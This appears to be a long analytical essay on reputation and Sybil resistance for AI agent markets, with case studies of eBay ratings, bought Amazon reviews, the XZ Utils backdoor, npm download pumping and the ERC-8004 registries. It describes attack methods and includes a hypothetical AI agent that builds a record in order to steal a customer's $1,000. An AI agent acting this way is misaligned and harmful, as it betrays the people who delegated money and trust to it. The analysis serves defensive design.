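A system can also protect its honest users even if attackers gain some advantage. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol under which honest users choosing among items such as films or restaurants do nearly as well as if they had known the best ones in advance. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which concern whether an attacker can gain rank or free work, because an attacker might gain a little of either and still do honest users very little harm.

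### Whether the premises hold in agent markets

Markets for AI agents differ from these models in ways that could help. Payments may be public, operators may have to pay for identities, and a market could hold raters liable for their recommendations.

*Public payments* remove Seuken and Parkes's premise that only the two parties can see a transaction. They also make it harder to invent work that nobody paid for. But colluders can still make real payments to each other. An attacker can also pay its own Sybils and have them pay it back, reusing the same small sum and losing only the transaction fees. A public ledger makes Cheng and Friedman's attack easier, because the attacker can see the graph it needs to copy.

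Payments help more when a contract ties them to the work. Seuken and Parkes note that currency would then be Sybil-proof, because an attacker would have to give its Sybils money before they could buy anything. This protects sellers against buyers who don't pay. It protects buyers only if the quality of the work can be checked before the seller is paid. A program can do that for some tasks, but those are the tasks where buyers least need transitive trust.

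*Paying for identities* limits the attacker's ratio of gain to work in Theorem 1, but the profit can still grow without limit. If each Sybil requires 0.1 units of work, the ratio never exceeds 10. A thousand Sybils, for example, require 10 + 100 = 110 units of work and bring in 1,000. The attack becomes unprofitable only when each identity costs more than the attacker can steal with it. Honest newcomers pay the same fee, and $5 would equal the price of more than 50 average agent purchases. Douceur's argument about puzzles also applies to money, because a fee that the poorest honest operator can afford will not stop a rich attacker.

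Douceur's result assumes that no authority certifies identities, so it doesn't apply when owners must pass a legal identity check. The check works only if it links all of an owner's agents to that owner, so that the market can count them as one party when they rate others. A certificate for each agent's domain name doesn't do this, because one person can own many domains.

*Liability* goes furthest, because it penalizes the false reports that *j* can make without loss in Theorem 1. In a *credit network*, B's trust in D is a promise to pay for what D consumes if D does not. Seuken and Parkes explain that this makes such networks Sybil-proof, since anyone who vouches for a Sybil has to pay its debts. This principle is the most useful idea in this literature, but it works only if the market applies it strictly.

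The guarantee has to cover the whole possible loss. If B puts down $10 for a Sybil that steals $50, B is still $40 ahead. The market also has to stop B from using the same $10 twice. Otherwise, a hundred Sybils could each accept a $1 job at once, backed by the same deposit, and take $100 before anybody complained. The market therefore has to set aside part of the deposit when each job begins, much as Variant 1 charges *j* for each unit as *i* does the work. Somebody also has to decide whether a job failed, or dishonest buyers will report failures to collect the deposit.

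Credit networks usually start from existing relationships, in which B has reason to believe that D will repay. If B and D are agents that have never met, B would have to investigate D first and would want a fee for taking the risk. If D fails 2% of the time, guaranteeing a nine-cent purchase costs B about a fifth of a cent on average. Finding out that failure rate could easily cost more than the purchase.

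## Fake reviews, retaliation and fresh starts in online markets

The theorems show what an attacker could gain under a given rule, but not how many people would try. Since the 1990s, eBay and Amazon have collected ratings in markets where traders' income depends on them. Neither site passes trust along chains, but any transitive score has to start from ratings like these and inherits their flaws.

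### Why eBay's buyers kept quiet

On eBay, the buyer pays before the seller ships, so the buyer takes most of the risk. Until 2007, buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and eBay published each rating immediately. A trader's score was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, counting each partner once. The score combined ratings from buying and selling, and about 65% of traders did both, so a bad rating received as a buyer could later hurt someone's sales.

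*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. Sellers often waited for the buyer to go first. When both parties left a rating that was negative, neutral or later withdrawn, the seller's came second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer's had been negative, compared with three days if it had been positive.

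Some sellers probably retaliated out of anger, but they also had practical reasons. Future buyers could see the retaliation in the seller's history and hesitate to complain. Two traders could also agree to withdraw their ratings, so a seller who had retaliated could offer to withdraw the negative rating if the buyer did the same.

Retaliation accounted for less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left ratings, because most unhappy buyers avoided provoking it. Two thirds of rated users had a perfect record, yet Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. Any score computed from these ratings would have missed most of the bad experiences.

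Reciprocity also helped get successful sales recorded, because sellers often promised a positive rating in return for one. A reform that removed every reason to reciprocate might have left eBay with too few ratings.

### Two repairs and a laboratory test

eBay considered two changes. *Blind* ratings would stay hidden until both sides had rated or the deadline had passed, so that neither could react to the other. Alternatively, eBay could keep the old ratings and add *detailed seller ratings*, which only buyers could give and which sellers would see only as averages.

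Bolton and colleagues tested both in a laboratory market with 192 students, who traded for real money over 60 rounds. In each round, three buyers bid for an item. The winner's payment went through automatically, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0% to 100%. Since buyers always paid, sellers had no honest reason to give a buyer a bad rating.

| | Old rules | Blind ratings | Detailed seller ratings |
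|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Increase in total gains from trade | – | 16% | 27% |

Both changes made a good score more informative. Only the 27% increase was statistically significant, and detailed seller ratings did not noticeably reduce the number of ratings, so the results favoured detailed seller ratings.

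eBay introduced detailed seller ratings in spring 2007. Some buyers then said one thing in public and another in private: about 15% of those who gave the lowest detailed rating still left a positive public one. They had good reason to. Among buyers who gave the lowest detailed rating, those who also left a negative public rating got one back 47% of the time, compared with 0.4% of those who left a positive one.

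In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings for buyers. Sellers could no longer use ratings to retaliate, but they also lost their public way of warning each other about bad buyers and had to rely on eBay to deal with them. eBay could accept this because buyers had fewer ways to cheat than sellers did. The rule would work less well in a market where either side could easily cheat the other.

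### What a good rating is worth

Many, but not all, studies of eBay find that sellers with higher scores earn more and are more likely to sell their items. Most of this evidence is correlational, and good sellers may also write better descriptions or take better photographs. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two early studies that suggest negative comments lowered prices for some kinds of product, but that found no clear effect from positive comments.

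Listings in the laboratory market did not differ in their descriptions or photographs. Bids started at 100 units, and each extra point on a seller's score was associated with a price about 5.6 units higher under the old rules and about 9 units higher with blind ratings. Buyers paid more for a good score when scores were more informative, so a reform that makes ratings more reliable also makes a fake rating more valuable.

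### Buying five stars on Amazon

*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, studied sellers who bought reviews in private Facebook groups. On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and more than 500 new requests. Research assistants joined the groups, picked about 1,500 products from the posts, and found them on Amazon. The researchers then tracked the ratings and sales of these products and of competing ones.

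A seller would post a photograph of the product and some search terms, but no link, because Amazon might have detected one. The reviewer found the product, paid the full price, left a five-star review and received a refund through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24. The seller got the purchase price back from Amazon, less its fees, so the main cost of a review was the product itself. Amazon marked these reviews as verified purchases because the reviewer had bought the product, and the proof of payment didn't show the PayPal refund.

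When a fake review campaign began, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Sellers often cut prices and advertised at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews. To estimate that effect, He and colleagues used an event in March 2020, when Amazon unexpectedly deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Some sellers had just started campaigns and got little benefit from the reviews they bought. Comparing these sellers with those who had bought reviews at other times, He and colleagues estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

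Ratings after the campaigns suggest that the fake reviews misled buyers. Within eight weeks, the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. That share rose most for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days. Some angry buyers may have exaggerated to bring down an inflated average, but the fake reviews had still misled them. These results seem to count against some economic models, which predict that good new products will use fake reviews to get noticed, much like advertising, because they have more to gain from early sales. Fake reviews could be harmless if that were the case.

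Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on competing ones, so it was deleting many of the right reviews. But half the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, and half the campaigns lasted six days or less. The sellers had usually made their extra sales by the time Amazon acted.

### How shared reviewers gave the buyers away

Sellers who buy fake reviews can ask for ones that sound natural, but only a limited number of people are willing to write them. *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) used this limit to identify the sellers' products. It linked two products in a network if the same person had reviewed both. Ordinary products rarely share many reviewers because they draw on millions of customers. Products with fake reviews were tightly linked to each other.

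One useful measure was the *clustering coefficient*, the share of pairs among a product's neighbours that are linked to each other. Three neighbours form three pairs, so if two of those pairs share reviewers, the coefficient is 2/3. The researchers trained a program on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. It classified 81% of products correctly using this coefficient and one other network measure, 77% using only the text of the reviews, and 86% using all the available information.

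The program is accurate enough to choose products for investigation, but not to punish sellers automatically. The best version caught 83% of the products with fake reviews and wrongly flagged 12% of the others, although some of those flagged may have bought reviews elsewhere. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 products have fake reviews. The program would flag about 42 of them and 113 others, so nearly three quarters of the flagged products would have no fake reviews.

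He and colleagues warn that if Amazon banned every suspected seller, sellers could get competitors banned by buying fake reviews for them. They suggest ranking suspicious products lower in search results instead. That limits the damage from a mistake, but sellers could still use fake reviews to push a competitor's products down the rankings.

Someone outside the company can now do much of this work. Using only public data, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) identified 92% of the reviewers that researchers had independently observed being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products seen in the Facebook groups. In Amazon data from 2023, the method found nearly 20% of five-star reviews in patterns that strongly suggest coordinated recruitment. Some of those reviews may be genuine, but the market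 for fake reviews had clearly survived years of deletions.

### The law on fake reviews

A US federal rule on fake reviews took effect in October 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains that the rule bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, and payments that depend on a review being positive or negative. It also bans undisclosed reviews by insiders, supposedly independent review sites that a company controls, misleading suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers. The Facebook refunds would break the rule even though the reviewers were real customers, because sellers paid only for five stars.

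Enforcement began slowly. By December 2025 the FTC had sent ten warning letters and alleged a violation in one case, against Growth Cave, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and offering free products for five-star reviews, and the company settled.

A month later, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes allegations that the company invented local repair businesses, gave these Sybil identities nearby addresses and five-star reviews, and took customers' money without employing any technicians. In November, the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over several FTC claims, including that it had suppressed negative reviews, according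 to Newsroom America.

The rule bans fake reviews whether a person or a program wrote them, but the FTC has become more lenient towards companies that make the programs. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews, then set the order aside in December 2025. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the FTC had come to consider its complaint legally insufficient and to believe that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

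The text of a review is now a weaker clue to whether it is fake, because anyone can use AI to generate thousands of fluent, varied reviews. AI doesn't provide an established Amazon account or a record of real purchases, so the network method should hold up better than text analysis as long as such accounts remain hard to get.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

A seller with a ruined rating can also start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation is possible when new names are free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the full record attached to a name, but not who is behind it.

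Suppose the market is large and each player has a 10% chance of leaving after each round, with a newcomer replacing everyone who leaves. If names are permanent, the other players can punish a cheat by cheating them in the next round. The cheat gains 1 in this round but has a 90% chance of still being there to lose 2 in the next, so the average loss of 1.8 is larger than the gain.

If players can change names freely and everyone treats newcomers well, a player can cheat in every round, change names each time, and earn 2 per round instead of 1. To prevent this, established players have to put newcomers at a disadvantage. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating even though established players sometimes cheat them. With these payoffs, established players must cheat newcomers about 58.5% of the time.

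- A newcomer has a 90% chance of meeting an established player, which yields 0.415 × 1 − 0.585 × 1 = −0.17 on average, and a 10% chance of meeting another newcomer, which yields 1. The average is about −0.05.
- An established player earns 1 from other established players and 1.585 on average from newcomers. The overall average is about 1.06.
- An established player who cheats another gains 1, then has a 90% chance of returning as a newcomer and earning 1.11 less. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, which cancels the gain.

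An honest newcomer therefore gives up about 1.05 in the first round because other people could change their names. Over an average stay, it recovers about half of that by cheating later newcomers. The rest is a net loss, so players earn about 5% less on average than they would with permanent names.

In real markets, newcomers' dues are less crude. A new seller accepts lower prices, or a new buyer waits while the seller checks that the payment has cleared. Friedman and Resnick mention card traders who expected the person without a reputation to send their cards first.

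Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than distrusting every newcomer. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated seems fairer, but it would make little difference, because in a large market somebody cheats by accident in almost every round. If each of 1,000 players has a 1% chance of doing so in each round, only about one round in 23,000 will have no cheating.

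Their proof has two main steps. The first is that established players must earn enough more than newcomers, on average, to make starting again unattractive. The second is that the least wasteful way to create this gap is for established players to cheat newcomers, because the cheater's gain and the newcomer's loss both widen it. Having newcomers start with small deals among themselves would waste more.

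### Fees and names that cannot be replaced

An *entry fee* can replace the dues without anyone having to cheat. In the example, a fee of 1.11 is enough, because a cheat has a 90% chance of returning and paying it. But if rich players care only a hundredth as much about money, the fee must be 111 to deter them, and a poor player who expects to earn 10 over an average stay would never join.

The operator could return the fees to players, but those who stayed only briefly would get back less than they paid, and others might stay just to collect. Friedman and Resnick also mention deposits that cheaters would forfeit, but these require an authority to decide who cheated.

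Their preferred remedy is a *once-in-a-lifetime name*. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies only one pseudonym per person for each market. Other players can distrust anyone without such a certificate. A *blind signature* keeps the pseudonym private:

1. The player creates a new pair of keys to serve as the pseudonym.
2. The player disguises the public key mathematically and sends it to the intermediary, with a signature that proves the player's real identity.
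3. The intermediary checks that this person has not had a certificate for the market before, then signs the disguised key without seeing what it is.
4. The player removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, but the intermediary can't tell which pseudonym it belongs to.

A player who uses the new name immediately may reveal their identity to the intermediary, which can compare times, so waiting is safer. Someone could still get several names by borrowing other people's identities.

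How broadly a market is defined also matters. If each name covers only one type of product, a cheat can start again with a clean record in another. A single name for the whole internet would prevent this, but it would also link together everything else the person does online.

### What is left without a platform

Most of these defences depend on a company that controls the market. Amazon can delete reviews, demote products and close accounts. eBay knows who bought what, and it can hide which buyer gave which detailed rating. A public registry of AI agents' ratings that shows who wrote each one would expose critics to retaliation again. The FTC needs a defendant that it can identify and that a court can reach, and a once-in-a-lifetime name needs someone to check identities.

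Anyone can search public ratings for shared reviewers without the platform's help. This method caught Amazon sellers because reviewers were scarce enough that sellers shared them. But if new identities are free, an operator can create a different rater for every rating, and the products will have no reviewers in common.

An open market can charge entry fees, because they don't require anyone to judge conduct. It can also treat newcomers worse until they have built a good record. But Friedman and Resnick assume that the public record is true, and in an open market a newcomer can escape this treatment by faking trades with its own Sybils. If buyers respond by distrusting every record they can't check, honest sellers can't escape it by building a record either.

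A buyer can still rely on its own experience and on raters it already knows. It can also give a stranger a small job first and increase the stakes gradually, which limits the loss if the stranger cheats early. Starting small does not protect against a stranger willing to do good work for years before cheating.

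## Trust earned in order to be abused: XZ Utils and faked package popularity

In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems use. Tan did useful work for more than two years, became one of the project's maintainers, and then planted a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

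*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack. Tan sent a first, harmless change on 29 October 2021, then sent more. Lasse Collin, who had led the project since the 2000s, began accepting them in February 2022.

In April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that Tan's changes were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Over the following weeks both pressed Collin to hand over control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an "unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin pass one of the two versions to someone else. By 29 June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the email addresses behind this campaign have not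 been found anywhere else, even in leaked data, so they were probably fakes created to help Tan.

By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In March 2023, Tan published a release for the first time and arranged to receive the bug reports from a Google service that tests open-source programs.

Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in. Debian added the new version to its "unstable" edition two days later, and Tan wrote to a Fedora developer to get it into Fedora too. When testers began to see errors, Tan released version 5.6.1 with a supposed fix. Another apparently fake persona, "Hans Jansen", asked Debian to adopt it. Messages from more unknown addresses supported the request, and Debian adopted the version on 27 March.

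Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He was not investigating Tan. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) writes that he first suspected Debian's own package, then found that the original project had shipped the backdoor. He warned Debian on 28 March, 33 days after the first bad release.

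### A good record until the last moment

Almost any reputation system would have rated Tan highly the week before the attack. Tan's early changes still look harmless. Tan also had a recommendation from Collin, who had worked with Tan directly and understood the program better than anyone. Time decay, which gives recent work more weight, would not have lowered Tan's score, because Tan's most recent work was also the most responsible. If a system had counted 200 good contributions and no bad ones before the attack, adding the backdoor would have lowered Tan's share of good contributions from 100% to 99.5%.

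Kumar and Ens were easier to doubt than Tan, since neither had any record. A trust score would have given their opinions no weight, but they only had to make an overworked volunteer feel that he was letting people down while Tan was available to help.

Many people besides Collin then came to trust Tan indirectly. Most users of Debian or Fedora had probably never heard of Tan, but they trusted their *distribution*, the organisation that assembles a Linux system from many separate projects. The distribution trusted XZ's maintainers, and Collin had made Tan one of them. As with web certificates, trust didn't weaken along the chain, because installed software works in full however many intermediaries vouched for it.

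The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, through a link that was especially hard to see. Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH in a way that made it load XZ's code indirectly, while Arch Linux had not. An administrator who had carefully considered whether to trust OpenSSH's developers could still depend on Tan through a connection those developers hadn't made.

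The damage stayed small because distributions release new versions to testers first. TechTarget reports that Ubuntu, Amazon Linux and the main business versions of Red Hat and SUSE escaped, and quotes Freund as saying that the bad versions had mostly reached pre-release systems. This practice limits how many computers any author can harm, however good the author's reputation, but it helped here only because Freund noticed the problem before the bad versions spread more widely.

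### Faked downloads

In September 2026 the security firm JFrog reported a group that had faked a record on npm, a registry where developers share packages of code, rather than earning one as Tan did. According to *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), a newsletter from the security company Reput.io, JFrog had followed the group for six months and named its campaign Equation of Compromise. The group's two dozen packages, which posed as mathematics and finance tools, had more than 370 million recorded downloads in total. Almost all came from throwaway projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that only reinstalled the packages day after day. The group stole about €250,000 in cryptocurrency.

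One package from the same batch, indexed-btree, imitated the name of a genuine package, sorted-btree. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports that its download count reached the millions. Its malicious code ran only when someone used the package, so scanners that monitor installation could not detect it.

Developers check download counts because users of a popular package would presumably have noticed if it had problems. But a count doesn't show whether the downloads came from independent users, or from people at all. Amazon's sellers had to recruit a real customer for each bought review and refund the purchase, while download counts can be raised without any customers. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who uploaded more than 700 versions of a package called ambar-src and got over 50,000 downloads in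 three days, because automated systems fetch new versions as they appear. Some of those systems are security scanners, so attempts to check the package also made it look more popular.

Attackers had used this trick before 2026. In *Russian hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages*, McCarty (2025) found ten malicious packages with millions of apparent downloads. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by ReversingLabs, worries that AI coding tools recommend packages by popularity and so pass the deception on to developers.

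Still, a genuinely popular package that attackers take over is far more dangerous than one whose popularity is faked. Researchers at the data company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) reports that only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had compromised, but these accounted for more than 99% of recorded downloads. On average, a compromised package had over a thousand times as many downloads as one that was malicious from the start. Downloads are a crude measure of harm, for the reasons above, but that can't explain much of a gap this large.

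### Lists of people to trust

Some open-source projects now keep explicit lists of the contributors they trust. The best-known tool for this is Vouch, which the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026. He explains in *Vouch*, the tool's documentation, that he made it because AI lets anyone generate a plausible change without understanding it, whereas contributing to a project used to take enough effort to deter most unqualified people.

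Vouch keeps a text file with one name per line. A maintainer adds someone by writing "vouch" in an online discussion, and can also "denounce" someone, with a reason. The software can automatically close any proposed change from a person who isn't on the list. Each project decides whom to vouch for and what the consequences are. Willison (2026) quotes Hashimoto's launch statement: "I'm not the value police for the world."

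A project can also configure Vouch to read other projects' lists, so that a contributor trusted by one project is automatically trusted by another. If twenty projects accept each other's lists, an attacker has to win over only the least careful of them, as with certificate authorities. One maintainer with a grudge can also get somebody blocked in all twenty.

The documentation calls Vouch experimental, names one project that uses it (Ghostty, Hashimoto's terminal program), and gives no figures on results. Vouch seems well suited to its purpose, keeping out careless strangers. It would not have kept out Tan, who would have earned a place on XZ's list in 2022 and then been accepted by any project that relied on that list. But being on the list normally only lets someone propose changes, which a maintainer can still review, whereas Collin had given Tan much more access.

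### When a long deception pays

Let *G* be the gain from one betrayal, *R* the cost of building the good record, and *F* the future income that the betrayer gives up. A long deception pays if

*G* > *R* + *F*

Many attackers face a less strict test than this. Someone who never wanted to trade honestly gives up no income, so *G* only has to exceed *R*. An operator who already has a good record doesn't need to build one, so *G* only has to exceed *F*. Tan's record took more than two years of skilled work, but the work on XZ was unpaid, so there was no income to lose. An attacker who can buy an established identity, as some registries for AI agents allow, pays the market price instead of building a record.

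Suppose an AI agent translates 100 short documents a day. For its first 90 days it charges one cent less than each job costs, to attract customers, so *R* is $90. After that it makes a profit of one cent per job, or $365 over the next year, and its operator plans no further ahead than that. A customer now lets the agent spend $1,000 on the customer's behalf. Stealing the money is profitable, because $1,000 is more than the $455 total of *R* and the year's profit.

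Time decay doesn't change this. If ratings lose half their weight every 30 days, the agent's 90-day record carries 87.5% of the weight of an endless record of the same steady work. The attacker only has to keep working until the day of the theft. Decay may even help the attacker by making *R* smaller, because three months of good work count almost as much as ten years. It also makes the score fall faster once the cheating starts, but that matters only to someone who plans to cheat repeatedly under the same name.

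A cap on exposure works because it reduces *G*. Suppose the market never lets the agent control more than $50 of other people's money. A theft brings in at most $50, which is less than the $90 it cost to build the record and much less than the $365 of future profit. Extra identities don't help, since each costs $90 to build up and lets the agent steal only $50.

Like a voucher's deposit, the cap has to cover all the agent's open jobs together. Otherwise, an agent with twenty $50 jobs could again steal $1,000. Each job has to count toward the cap until the customer has had time to discover a theft, which could take months for a backdoor. The cap also has to reflect what an attacker would actually pay to build a record. If someone can fake the agent's record for $1, the way the npm group faked its downloads, each identity makes a $49 profit under the same $50 cap.

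This protection also keeps honest agents from getting large jobs. Raising the cap as an agent's score improves would let them take some of those jobs, but it is safe only if the cap rises more slowly than the cost of earning the score.

### Who pays when a subcontractor cheats

Collin's position resembles that of any agent that delegates work. Suppose A hires B, B hires C for part of the job, and A loses $20 if C fails. For C, B can choose a careful agent that charges $4 and fails 1% of the time or a careless one that charges $3 and fails 10% of the time. The careless one saves B $1 but adds $1.80 to A's average loss, so hiring it is wasteful.

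B's choice depends on who owes A the $20, and on whether C will still be there to pay. If C does pay, it will raise its price to cover what it expects to owe, and B will see the true cost under any of these rules. If C can vanish, the rules differ:

| Who owes the $20 | B's choice if C pays its share | B's choice if C vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | Careful | Careless |
| B alone | Careful | Careful |
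| Half each | Careful | Careless |
| B, who can then claim it from C | Careful | Careful |

If the system penalizes only C, B's operator can create C as a Sybil, let it take the blame and then replace it, while B's record stays clean.

If the charge is split equally and C vanishes, choosing the careless subcontractor adds only 90 cents to what B expects to owe and saves B $1. B would choose differently only if its share of the $20 were more than about $11.

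Charging B alone corrects B's incentives, and A doesn't need to know that C exists. But C loses only B's business and can go on to cheat others, who get no warning. The last rule addresses both problems by having B compensate A in full, then recover what it can from C and report C's failure. A must not collect the full amount from both, because it would then make $20 on every failure and have a reason to report false ones.

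Scores can be divided the same way. C's failure should lower C's rating for the work and B's rating for choosing and checking subcontractors. If B translated its own part well, its rating as a translator should not change.

Making B pay has drawbacks too. B will avoid newcomers whose failure rate it can't estimate. Similarly, agents who vouch for others in Seuken and Parkes's Variant 2 do better to say nothing about honest strangers. The rule also protects A only up to the amount B can pay.

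A penalty also works only if B can tell a careful subcontractor from a careless one. Collin could not have caught Tan by examining Tan's record more closely, and a penalty might only have led Collin, an unpaid volunteer, to give up the project sooner. He would have had a better chance of stopping the attack if the project had required a second person to check each release before it went out.

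## The ERC-8004 reputation registry for AI agents

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to rate AI agents in public registries that follow ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain together). De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025 to help agents choose and deal with each other across company boundaries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how people used the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

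### Three registries

Each registry is a *smart contract*, a program stored on a blockchain that anyone can run for a small fee.

- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a token. The token can link to a registration file with the agent's name, its description and its *endpoints*, the addresses at which other programs can reach it.
- The *reputation registry* stores feedback about agents.
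- The *validation registry* is meant to store the results of independent checks, for instance by someone who reruns a job.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* describes uses ranging from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis, with stronger checks when more is at stake. But for now, buyers have only feedback to rely on. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry operating on the main networks, and the *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* documentation for Base, one of the three blockchains, lists only the other two contracts.

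A feedback record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's account, a numerical value and up to two tags indicating what the value measures. A record can also include an endpoint and a link to a file with more details, according to Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registry.

The contract can average the values in these records, but only for a list of reviewers that the caller supplies. It does not turn the records into a reputation score. Buyers, or services that advise them, have to decide which reviewers to include and how much weight to give each one.

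The contract rejects feedback from an agent's owner or authorised operators, but they can get around this with another account. Anyone else can rate any agent without having used it. Early drafts required an agent to authorise each client before the client could leave feedback, but the deployed contracts do not. The requirement would have made slander harder, but it would also have let agents refuse authorisation to customers they expected to complain.

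### Selling an agent with its record

The identity token is the same type of token that people use to trade digital art. Its owner can transfer it to anyone, and the feedback stays attached to the agent's number, so an operator can sell an identity along with its good record.

Suppose the translation agent from the previous section expects to earn $365 over the next year, and its operator would never steal the $1,000 that a customer lets the agent spend. The operator might still sell the agent for $600 to someone who would steal the money. The operator then gets more than the agent was expected to earn, and the buyer gains $400, so a market in identities tends to move good records towards the people who can profit most from abusing them.

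Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agent identities changed hands, in a total of 1,961 transfers, all within about two weeks of registration. But transfers are not necessarily sales. Xiong and colleagues describe platforms that register agents in bulk and then hand them to users. One account had passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens this way.

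In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent may not perform as well for a new owner. A proposed add-on, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would make the token non-transferable. An operator could still sell the secret key that controls the agent, though the buyer would have to trust the seller not to keep a copy. A simpler precaution is to ignore all feedback from before the latest transfer, which the blockchain records. This would not detect the sale of a key either, because the token would stay in the same account.

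### Registrations and working agents

Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 agents and 155,300 feedback records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
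| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file. On BSC, most agents had a valid file, but about half of them had the same description, which called the agent an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". Some placeholders are harmless, because an operator may want to reserve an identity before launching an agent.

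The shares of agents that work may be lower than 3%, 4% and 15%, because the researchers checked only whether the file declared an endpoint, not whether the endpoint responded. The paper's abstract nonetheless calls these endpoints "live".

Later counts are higher but not fully consistent. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 386,665 agents and 527,270 feedback records on 26 blockchains on 3 August. BSC had 62% of the agents and Base had 79% of the feedback. But their totals for agents on Ethereum and Base, and for feedback on BSC, are lower than the May totals. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, counted 34,019 agents on Ethereum by 9 June, which is consistent with 32,343 in May but not with the 29,172 that Jin and colleagues reported for August. The May figures are probably more complete. Jin and colleagues took their totals from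 a public interface, which may leave out some entries.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered agents by October. At the beginning of December, the commercial tracker Aspern showed 2.36 million registrations and 911,582 ratings. Registering is cheap enough that the number could have quadrupled in two months, but Aspern may count differently, so its total is weak evidence of growth.

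On 30 November, Aspern tested whether agents respond by contacting 2,088 of the computers that host them. Only 613 replied, and 279 of those reported success. Some of the others that replied may also have been working, because a service that charges for access can answer a first request with a demand for payment, which doesn't count as success.

### Ratings without a common scale or evidence

The value in a feedback record can be a score out of 100, a yes or no, a response time or an amount of money, so a simple average across records is meaningless. If two reviewers give an agent 90 and 80 out of 100, and a third records that it earned $1,600, the average is 590. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures.

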